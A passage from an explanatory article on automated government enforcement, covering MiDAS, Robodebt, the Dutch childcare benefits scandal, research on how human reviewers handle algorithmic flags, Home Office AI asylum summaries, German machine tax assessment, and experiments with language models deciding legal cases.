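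The evidence suggests that CMS made some mistakes. KFF Health News cites a June investigation by the Washington Post that found 43 legitimate hospices among those the task force had acted against, though "legitimate" was the newspaper's judgment and not a ruling. (KFF refers to suspended licences, but CMS suspends payments.) That would be about 5% of the total, and is probably a minimum because reporters are unlikely to have found every legitimate hospice. One hospice has publicly disputed its suspension in a press release, Sargsyan Group's *Loving Hands Hospice Challenges Medicare Payment Suspension* (2026), which gives few details of the evidence on either side.

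Court rulings may not settle whether a hospice committed fraud either, since a judge who dismisses a case for lack of jurisdiction has not decided that question. The continuing signs of fraud in Los Angeles do not show which hospices were innocent. *In LA County, hospice fraud warning signs persist* (Schrank, 2026) used public records to identify hospices with high live discharge rates and others clustered in buildings with no signage. That month CMS extended its nationwide freeze on new hospices and home health agencies by six months (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare can’t add new home health, hospice facilities for 6 more months*). Los Angeles may well have both a serious fraud problem and dozens of honest hospices that CMS suspended by mistake.

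In April, CMS admitted a significant error in figures it had used to help justify a fraud investigation in New York (Swenson and Price, 2026, *Vance and Oz announce numerous moves on Medicaid and Medicare fraud*). That error concerned a state's programme, and the state could respond through the press. A hospice with a dozen employees is less likely to get an error corrected before it runs out of money.

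### Michigan's software finds people guilty

A hospice is suspended before the investigation is finished, but in Michigan, people who had claimed unemployment benefits often learned they had been investigated only after the investigation was over. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared claims with wage records and information from employers. When these did not match, MiDAS could take the case to an official finding of fraud without any employee looking at it.

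The system first sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The claimant had about ten days to reply, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If nobody replied, or if the software rated the answers unsatisfactory, the system issued a determination that the person had committed fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal, but could miss that deadline too if the notice went to the same unused account. After that, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

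The mismatch itself was sometimes an artefact of how the system calculated earnings. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that it spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to be earning $500 a week while claiming benefits.

Fraud also requires intent, which wage records cannot show. A claimant may have misread a question, or the employer may have reported the wrong dates. An investigator would have had to ask about this and weigh the answer, but MiDAS could treat an unanswered questionnaire as an admission of fraud.

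Grant Bauserman, one of those accused, received notices in December 2014 that he had committed fraud and owed nearly $20,000. He protested promptly, but the agency still seized his tax refunds the following year. In September 2015, months after the seizure, it decided the accusation was wrong and declared its notices void.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and, under pressure from the lawsuit, re-examined old cases. It withdrew 93% of the fraud findings in a first batch of 22,427. The completed review covered 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and the agency reversed about 85% of them, or some 34,000. Employees had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and the agency reversed about 44% of those. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure how much the employees helped. A reversal meant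 only that the agency could not support the fraud charge, and some of the people accused may still have been overpaid by mistake.

If 85% of the automated findings were wrong, the software's precision was about 15%, as in the worked example of 100,000 cases, so it might have been a good source of leads. The agency instead treated each flag as a verdict, and 34,000 people had to discover and contest the verdicts against them.

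Bauserman and others sued for compensation under the state constitution's guarantee of due process. The agency argued that they had filed too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from when the state took someone's property, not from when it sent the notice. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), it held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of violation. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, up to nine years after the first collections. Because the case settled, no trial established who had approved the design and what they had known about it.

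### Australia makes people disprove an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simpler calculation than any used in Michigan, and no AI. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits from people who had not reported all their earnings. It had each person's income from the tax office, usually as a total for a year or a period of employment. But benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, so the software divided the total by the number of fortnights and assumed equal earnings in each.

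Suppose a woman works for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. (The figures are simplified.)

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
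| Income per fortnight according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she correctly received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit calculated from the average | no claim | A$75 |

The software calculates that she received A$425 too much in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. The tax office would have the same annual total for a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed the benefit anyway and hid his wages, so averaging does not distinguish between them. It will generally produce false debts for people with irregular incomes, such as students, casual workers and people who found a job partway through the year.

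The mismatch was still a legitimate lead. Before Robodebt, an official who saw one would usually ask the employer for pay records and calculate the debt fortnight by fortnight. From 2016 the government largely dropped this step and instead sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income online. Those who did not respond, or who could not produce payslips that were sometimes several years old, were often charged a debt based on their average income. Many also had to pay a 10% recovery fee. The government collected the money by reducing current benefits, seizing tax refunds and hiring debt collectors.

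This took much less work than investigating. The number of cases the government could start rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The work of checking passed to people who had less access to the evidence than the government, which had legal powers to get the records from employers. The subpostmasters accused by Britain's Post Office had faced much the same difficulty.

From 2017, some people won appeals at the administrative tribunal, whose members ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government generally didn't appeal these rulings to a court, so there was no public precedent and it could keep using the method on everybody else. The government changed course only after Deanna Amato, a local government worker whose tax refund it had seized, took it to the Federal Court. In November 2019 it conceded that her debt was unlawful because the averaged income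 could not support it.

Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a later class action settlement, found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would be inconsistent with the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

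The government has repaid the money it collected and cancelled the outstanding debts. The first settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen the case. The two amounts total A$587 million, in addition to the refunds.

A person can hardly be expected to refute a claim for which the government has no evidence, but a milder version of the policy might have been defensible. People know more than the government about where they worked, so the agency could reasonably have asked them about a discrepancy. If someone didn't reply, the agency could have requested the records itself and demanded repayment only if they showed a debt. This would have kept the useful part of the data match, but with far fewer cases and much smaller savings than ministers had promised.

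### How small mistakes cost Dutch parents everything

Averaging produced debts that people did not owe. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, some parents had made real mistakes, but the authorities made them repay far more than the mistakes were worth. The Dutch state pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, and the parents pay the rest of the bill themselves. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing for that year.

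Suppose a family's childcare bill is €12,000, of which an allowance covers €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000. If the parents can prove payment of only €1,500 of their share, the all-or-nothing rule requires them to repay the whole €10,000, although the childcare took place and nearly all the money went to pay for it. Under a proportional rule, they would keep about 96% of the allowance, because they have proved that percentage of the costs, and would owe about €417, one twenty-fourth as much.

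From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to help select which families faced this rule. Staff reviewed the new applications that scored highest, but the system did not show them why a family had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship as an indicator. It found this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority. The model selected people for checks but did not calculate debts, so its direct effect was to expose some groups to the rule more often than others.

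Officials caused much of the damage without the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and often treated all their customers as suspects. In 2014 it stopped the allowances of around 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised officials for stopping the payments before establishing what each family had done, and for then making parents wait far too long for an answer. Officials sometimes told parents who sent in their documents only that something was missing, not what it was. They also labelled many parents as intentional or grossly negligent, often on weak grounds. This label barred parents from an affordable repayment plan.

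The all-or-nothing rule came from how officials and judges read the law. The tax authority maintained that the legislation left it no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed for years. In October 2019, although the relevant legislation had not changed, the court reversed its position and held that the authority could take the parents' actual payments into account. Two years later, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

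These causes are easy to confuse because they affected many of the same people. Removing citizenship from the model would have made the selection less discriminatory, but a randomly selected family that was €500 short would still have had to repay €10,000. A proportional rule would have cut that family's debt to €417, even if a biased model had selected it. But that rule would not have helped the families in Eindhoven while their payments were stopped. They needed officials to look at each family's records before acting.

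A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all failed these parents, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It pays each of them at least €30,000 and covers higher losses if they can prove them. Many parents have therefore had to document their finances again, sometimes for years whose files the authority has lost.

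## What human reviewers do with a machine's flag

The usual remedy for mistakes like these is to have a person check the software's output before anyone acts on it, but this helps only if the reviewer can tell true flags from false ones. Michigan's agency had to withdraw many fraud findings even when employees had been involved in making them. Researchers have studied how well different groups of people judge such flags, including paid online workers, social workers and judges.

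### What a decent review achieves

In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the software produced 900 true flags and 4,950 false ones. Suppose careful reviewers keep 90% of the true flags and dismiss 60% of the false ones. The table compares them with reviewers who confirm every flag and reviewers who decide by coin toss.

| Reviewers | True flags kept | False flags kept | Share of flags dismissed | Precision |
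|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 900 | 4,950 | 0% | 15% |
| Toss a coin | 450 | 2,475 | 50% | 15% |
| Careful | 810 | 1,980 | 52% | 29% |

The careful reviewers clear 2,970 innocent people but also dismiss 90 real violations. Even so, 71% of the cases they forward are false. They would have to dismiss about 84% of the false flags for half of the remaining cases to be real violations.

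A second review of the same quality would raise precision to 48% if the second team formed its own view. If it deferred to the first team, precision would stay at 29%.

The careful reviewers dismiss almost the same share of flags as a coin toss would, so a high rate of overrides is as hard to interpret as a low one. The agency has to investigate a sample of both the confirmed and the dismissed flags to find out which were true.

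### Why false flags get through

A risk score at the top of a file can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In the case of the physiotherapy clinic whose billing tripled, a reviewer who opens the payroll first and finds four new therapists may conclude that the clinic has grown. If the reviewer sees a risk score of 95 out of 100 before opening the payroll, they may suspect that the clinic invented the therapists to justify its bills.

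Reviewers may also check a flag less carefully because they assume the software has already checked it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

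An office can create the same problem through its own procedures. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to confirm a flag but thirty to dismiss one, because she must justify each dismissal in writing. If she has to clear forty flags in an eight-hour day, she can dismiss at most 28% of them, although 85% are false. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks both make people rely on software too much.

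She may also fear wrongly dismissing a flag more than wrongly confirming one. If the clinic turns out to be a fraud, her name is on the dismissal. If she confirms a false flag, she can say that she followed the system, and the clinic may never prove her wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reports that people defer less to software when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Such accountability would help the clinic only if her managers looked into wrong confirmations as well as wrong dismissals.

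Giving reviewers the reasons for a flag can make matters worse. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in a recommendation even when it was wrong. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a related problem with an AI agent that investigated possible fraud and could depart from a statistical model's result if it gave reasons. The agent's reasons were coherent, but their coherence did not indicate better judgement and led to misplaced confidence. Reviewers would do well to treat a fluent explanation of why a clinic looks suspicious as part of the flag rather than as evidence for it.

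### Early experiments on scores and stereotypes

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 paid online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew the outcomes. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a risk score for each defendant, and everyone earned more money for more accurate predictions.

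The score was only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who had broken the terms of release and one who had not, it would have ranked them correctly about 67% of the time. Even so, participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and the more confident participants tended to do worse.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared the average predictions of the two groups:

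influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *r* is the risk score, *c* is the average prediction of people who did not see it, and *t* is the average prediction of people who did. If the first group predicts a 30% risk for a defendant, the score is 50%, and the second group predicts 42%, the influence is 0.6. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a risk above the score for Black defendants than for white ones.

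The score could therefore widen a racial gap even if it was equally accurate for both groups. The participants were not judges, though, and Green and Chen caution that judges might behave differently.

Three Dutch experiments came closer to studying real officials. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments did not show automation bias.

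The 904 participants in the second experiment followed the prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype, for instance when it gave a low rating to a teacher from an ethnic minority. This effect, which researchers call selective adherence, was also about equally strong whether the prediction came from software or a person.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually wary of discrimination. It is hard to know whether they would do as well ten years later, or whether officials in other countries would.

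Selective adherence matters because an agency that tests only its software could miss it. Suppose the software passes a fairness test, wrongly flagging 1,000 people in each of two ethnic groups. If reviewers dismiss 60% of the false flags in one group but 40% in the other, 400 innocent people in the first group and 600 in the second will still face an investigation.

### Professionals who can read the whole file

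Some of the best-known results on automation bias may apply more to online workers than to officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and often want to finish quickly. All four that did not find the bias gave experts a task from their own field. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that found the bias among experts doing realistic work.

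The largest recent field experiment took place at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether admissions officers would treat the same applicant differently if they saw a different score. Deliberately showing officers bad scores for some applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different past data. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 10 by their likelihood of admission.

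The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores were about two points apart on average. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers would see.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the experiment rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a rise of 1.1 points would have improved their chances by more than a quarter.

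The officers also worked under better conditions than many fraud reviewers. They could read each applicant's essays and recommendation letters, and the letters contained information the models had never used. The university did not reject anyone because of a low score or require officers to justify disagreeing with one. A reviewer who sees only the billing data that produced a flag has much less basis for disagreeing with it.

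Child welfare offers an example closer to enforcement. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether to open an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and others showing that the workers' decisions reduced the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children's cases to 9%, from the 20% that the software alone would have produced.

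These results do not hold in every office. Research by Sele and Chugunova, which the same paper cites, found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The Allegheny County workers had spoken to the caller and so had information the software lacked, which may explain much of their success.

### Judges who overrule a low risk score

People also reject good advice. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they may trust it less than they trust a person who makes more mistakes. A reviewer with this tendency, called algorithm aversion, would dismiss true flags along with false ones.

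Bail judges are the most studied example. From 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often detain people whom the software would have released. He calls these overrides detrimental. They clearly lead to more detention, but it is hard to show that they are less accurate, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free (the selective labels problem). A judge may also have good reason to expect more blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would not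 have committed one.

Reviewers can also apply overrides unequally. Albright's work on Kentucky, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The earlier Kentucky research had found no effect on racial disparities, so the evidence is not entirely consistent.

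Judges sometimes depart from a risk score for reasons it was not designed to measure. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but they were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk. Young people do reoffend more often, but many judges also consider youth a reason for mercy. Such an override makes the sentence match predicted risk less closely, but it is not necessarily a mistake. The same could be true when an insurance investigator lets a small clinic off with a warning.

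Whether the clinic billed for sessions that never happened is a different sort of question, because it has a correct answer. If an investigator dismisses the flag, someone can later call the patients and find out whether she was right. If fraud agencies were willing to reopen some dismissed cases, they could therefore measure the quality of overrides much better than criminal courts can.

An agency can also pay for scoring software that its staff mostly ignore. In a randomised trial that Lee and colleagues describe, giving judges a pretrial risk score hardly changed their decisions or what defendants later did.

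### The case against relying on human oversight

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all these policies share two flaws.

People generally cannot do what policies on human review ask of them. Officials in courts and welfare offices usually already have the authority to overrule the software, but Green finds that they often use that authority badly. Training and explicit instructions to check the software's output do not eliminate automation bias. Even people who do not follow a score blindly may give more weight to whatever it measures. In an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, a risk assessment made participants more cautious about granting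 government loans, which reduced the aid they approved by 8.3%.

The second flaw follows from the first. A legislator who worries that a tool is inaccurate may still vote for it if the bill requires a person to make the final decision. If that person cannot catch the tool's errors, the requirement has made a bad tool acceptable without making it safer. When something goes wrong, the caseworker who signed the decision takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the software and set her quota. Green writes that if officials do not trust a tool unless their staff frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

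One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court required warnings about the tool and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway. But a score could properly change other sentences even if it didn't change this one. His stronger objection is that the warnings gave judges no way to tell whether a particular score was wrong.

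Green's first claim now looks too broad. Much of his evidence came from laypeople in online experiments, and the admissions officers and child welfare workers did better than he would have predicted. Even a poor review can be useful. In the worked example, most of the flags that remained after careful review were still false, but the reviewers spared nearly 3,000 innocent people an investigation. Green accepts that governments should not simply abandon human review, but he objects to their treating it as sufficient.

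The second claim is harder to test, since it concerns what legislators and agencies would have done without the promise of oversight. Some tools plausibly would never have won approval. Others replaced unaided officials who had worse records than the tools, and in those cases the promise of human review may have helped bring about an improvement.

Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the software improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. The wide variation between studies is a good reason to require this evidence. Results from admissions officers at one university are a poor guide to how a contractor with forty flags a day will behave, so each agency needs evidence from its own reviewers. Requiring public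 approval is risky in fraud work, because a published account of how the software and its reviewers operate could help fraudsters evade both.

### Testing the examiners as well as the model

None of the experiments above involved fraud examiners. Ugale (2026) applies the same concerns to them in *Bias in the Loop*. He runs the Program Integrity Alliance, an American nonprofit that works to prevent fraud and waste in public spending. He distinguishes flaws in an AI model from the habits of the people who use it, such as relying too much on a risk score or looking for familiar kinds of fraud. He thinks these habits are predictable when people decide under pressure, rather than personal failings, and that an agency can therefore plan for them.

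Ugale wants pilots, audits and internal rules to cover how examiners use a tool as well as the model's accuracy. In the worked example, the agency would measure the share of true flags that reviewers keep and the share of false flags that they dismiss. If better procedures raised the share of false flags dismissed from 60% to 80%, precision after review would rise from 29% to 45% without any change to the software. The agency might achieve this by making dismissals as quick to record as confirmations, or by having staff look at the evidence before the score.

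This plan is easier to adopt than Green's and more modest, because the agency would still decide for itself whether to use the tool. But a pilot would have to resemble ordinary work to be useful. Examiners who know someone is studying them and have an hour for each file may catch errors they would miss in a normal week.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* found that 25% of surveyed organisations said they used AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% in 2024. Only 18% tested their models for bias or unfairness, although 75% of respondents called it an important factor in adopting the technology. Just 6% felt completely confident explaining how such models make anti-fraud decisions, and an examiner who cannot explain a flag will struggle to argue against it.

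### What an asylum summary leaves out

A summary of a case file, like a prosecutor's AI-drafted memo, can mislead an official by leaving out important facts. Britain's Home Office is in a dispute over this risk because it uses AI summaries in asylum cases.

The department uses two tools, both built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report published on 12 October 2026 by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, says that all asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

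The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the best evidence in the reviewers' favour. In a 2024 pilot of the summary tool, caseworkers who used it reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than colleagues without it, a saving of 32%. These figures imply they still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so they were probably not just reading the summary. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

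But the pilot could not show how caseworkers respond to a bad summary, because specialists read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluators interviewed some caseworkers to find out whether they relied on the tool too much, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people often do not notice such an influence. In the survey, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

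Since the national rollout, specialists have checked only a small sample of summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that between April and July 2026 the Home Office examined 203 summaries from an estimated 70,000 cases, or about 0.3%. At the first stage 22% failed. At a second stage 30 of 56 failed, and those 30 were about 15% of the whole sample. If the sample was representative, between 10,000 and 15,500 applicants had a summary that the department's own experts would have rejected.

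That estimate is uncertain. Open Rights Group could not establish exactly what counted as a failure, so the new rates may not be comparable with the pilot's 9%. A summary could also fail because of an error that made no difference to the case. The group also notes that average monthly decisions were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing or the mix of cases could explain the drop, so it does not show that the tools slowed anyone down.

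Suppose an applicant gives the wrong month for her arrest early in the interview and corrects herself thirty pages later in the transcript. If the summary includes the first date but not the correction, she will appear to contradict her written statement. A caseworker who then checks the transcript may find the wrong date, take it as confirmation that she is unreliable, and skim past the correction. He has read the transcript and made the decision himself, but the summary influenced what he looked for. The pilot's summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made this kind of mistake harder to catch.

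The Home Office answers that trained caseworkers decide every claim. A spokesperson said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Green warns about this kind of reassurance. It may be true, but it does not answer the objection. In a June briefing, Open Rights Group (2026) argued that the tools "shape the information that is seen" and that a human signature on the final decision does not change that.

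The applicant is the person most likely to spot an omission, because she knows what she said. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that applicants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. The department also does not tell them that it uses one. Sending each summary to the applicant or her lawyer would use up some of the time the tool saves, but it would extend checking from 0.3% of cases to all of them.

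A current model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch, because a caseworker who has read two hundred accurate summaries in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the department, has asked the group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspector had found in 2025 that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. These would be more informative than the pilot only if they included cases in which the summary was wrong and recorded whether the caseworker noticed.

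## When software issues the decision itself

If reviewers confirm nearly everything the software produces, an agency may question whether it needs them. For some kinds of cases, agencies have already removed the reviewers, so software issues the fine, refusal or tax bill, and an official looks at it only if someone objects.

### Fines, claims and tax bills

A speed camera measures a car's speed and photographs its number plate. A computer subtracts a margin for measurement error, looks up the registered owner and prints a penalty notice. In many places the owner must pay no matter who was driving, so nobody needs to identify the driver. Some cities have a technician or police officer look at each photograph first. Baltimore did, but in 2012 it fined a man $40 for driving at 38 miles an hour when his car was stopped at a red light. He could prove the mistake because the notice came with time-stamped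 photographs and a video that showed the car was not moving. An audit for the city put the cameras' error rate at about 10%.

Medicare's automatic controls on claims, called prepayment edits, refuse some claims outright. Some edits deny claims with missing information, and others deny services that a provider should not bill together. According to GAO, automated denials prevented $132 million in payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, about five times the $27 million prevented by reviews in which staff read medical records before payment. But many improper claims are found only when someone reads the records and applies clinical judgment. The physiotherapy clinic could bill for sessions that never took place and pass every edit if it filled in the forms correctly.

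The IRS must usually give taxpayers a chance to go to the Tax Court before billing them for extra tax, but it can skip this step when it corrects an arithmetic mistake on a return. The taxpayer then has 60 days to object and doesn't need to provide proof. If the taxpayer objects, the IRS must cancel the extra tax and follow the ordinary procedure if it still wants the money. This remedy is generous to people who know about it, but in 2021 the IRS left the deadline out of millions of notices.

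All of these decisions apply a fixed rule to facts that a device recorded or that both sides can look up. The sums are usually small, and people who object can often get mistakes corrected without a lawyer. Michigan's MiDAS went beyond these limits by ruling on whether people had meant to deceive the state, and Australia's Robodebt did so by guessing people's fortnightly earnings.

### How Germany assesses tax returns by machine

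German law draws a similar line for public authorities in general. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, software may issue an official decision by itself only if a specific legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor room for its own assessment. Tax offices follow a separate statute, the Fiscal Code, and section 155(4) lets them assess tax entirely by machine unless an official has reason to handle the case. The deduction for commuting follows from a fact, the distance between home and work. An official decides whether collecting a tax debt would be unfair and the debt should be written off, because that is a matter of discretion.

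The tax office's software compares each return with information the office already holds, such as wages reported by employers. If the taxpayer has used a special free-text box to explain something unusual, the return goes to an official. Risk management software searches the remaining returns for implausible-looking entries, and officials check the ones it flags. Section 88(5) of the code also requires tax offices to select enough returns at random for a full check by officials, to let officials pull out any return themselves, and to review regularly whether the risk software works. The software calculates the tax and issues the assessment for the other returns. The taxpayer has a month to object, free of charge, and if they do, an official must re-examine the whole case.

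The risk software only selects which returns a person will see, so a false flag normally means some delay and a few questions for the taxpayer. But the tax code forbids publishing details of that software if this could undermine equal and lawful taxation, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for a gap like the one in American tax audits. The system also relies on taxpayers to notice when an automatic assessment is too high.

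### Language models as judges

The German rule assumes that software cannot exercise judgment. This is less obvious for language models, which can read both sides' arguments, apply a precedent and write an opinion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested a language model on an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The case closely followed a real one from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, which had convicted a general for supporting troops that committed atrocities. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

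The case had four versions, in which the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction and the defendant either regretted the violence or mocked the tribunal. His attitude had no obvious bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decided each version 25 times. When the precedent supported upholding a remorseful defendant's conviction, the model upheld it every time. Law students had done so 91% of the time, but the judges only 40%.

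The judges had about an hour, and three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision. GPT-4o never did this, but its task was easier in one respect. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from summaries.

When Posner and Saran told the model that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, its decisions still did not favour the remorseful defendant, but precedent no longer had a clear effect on them. An agency that adjusted a model's instructions to make its decisions kinder could therefore change some other aspect of them without noticing.

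A newer model did better on a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a dispute over a car accident that other researchers had given to 61 federal judges. A badly injured passenger was due $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The only question was which state's law applied. Some versions of the case were set in Wyoming, where a fixed rule required the court to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Others were set in South Dakota, where the court had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived.

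GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases, so some of them probably wanted the victim to receive full compensation. Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the expected answer was an error, since the South Dakota standard arguably lets judges weigh other connections.

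The Wyoming rule doesn't give judges that freedom. The published figures imply that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's, averaged over the versions for each state. GPT-5 therefore followed the law about 23 percentage points more often than judges did under the Wyoming rule, where the right answer was clearest. That is roughly half the gap in the headline result. These shares are rough because only about eight judges saw each version.

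The researchers ran the same test on seven other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

All of these models are now at least a year old, so the weakest results are a poor guide to current ones.

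In both experiments the facts were already settled and the model only had to apply the law, but establishing the facts is the hardest part of most enforcement cases. A tribunal hearing the clinic's case would mainly have to decide whether the patients attended, perhaps by weighing a therapist's testimony against an appointment book. It is also unclear how consistently a model would decide a close case. Posner and Saran cite research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models often answered the same legal question differently when asked again, in up to half of the queries for some models.

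Judges already use AI tools as assistants. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used them in their judicial work, and 30% had used them for legal research. In private arbitration, software has begun to draft the decision itself.

### Arbitration with an AI draft

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a service for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Law360's *2026 Intl Arbitration Trends* adds that these disputes can involve at most $25,000 and that the association trained the software on more than 1,500 past awards.

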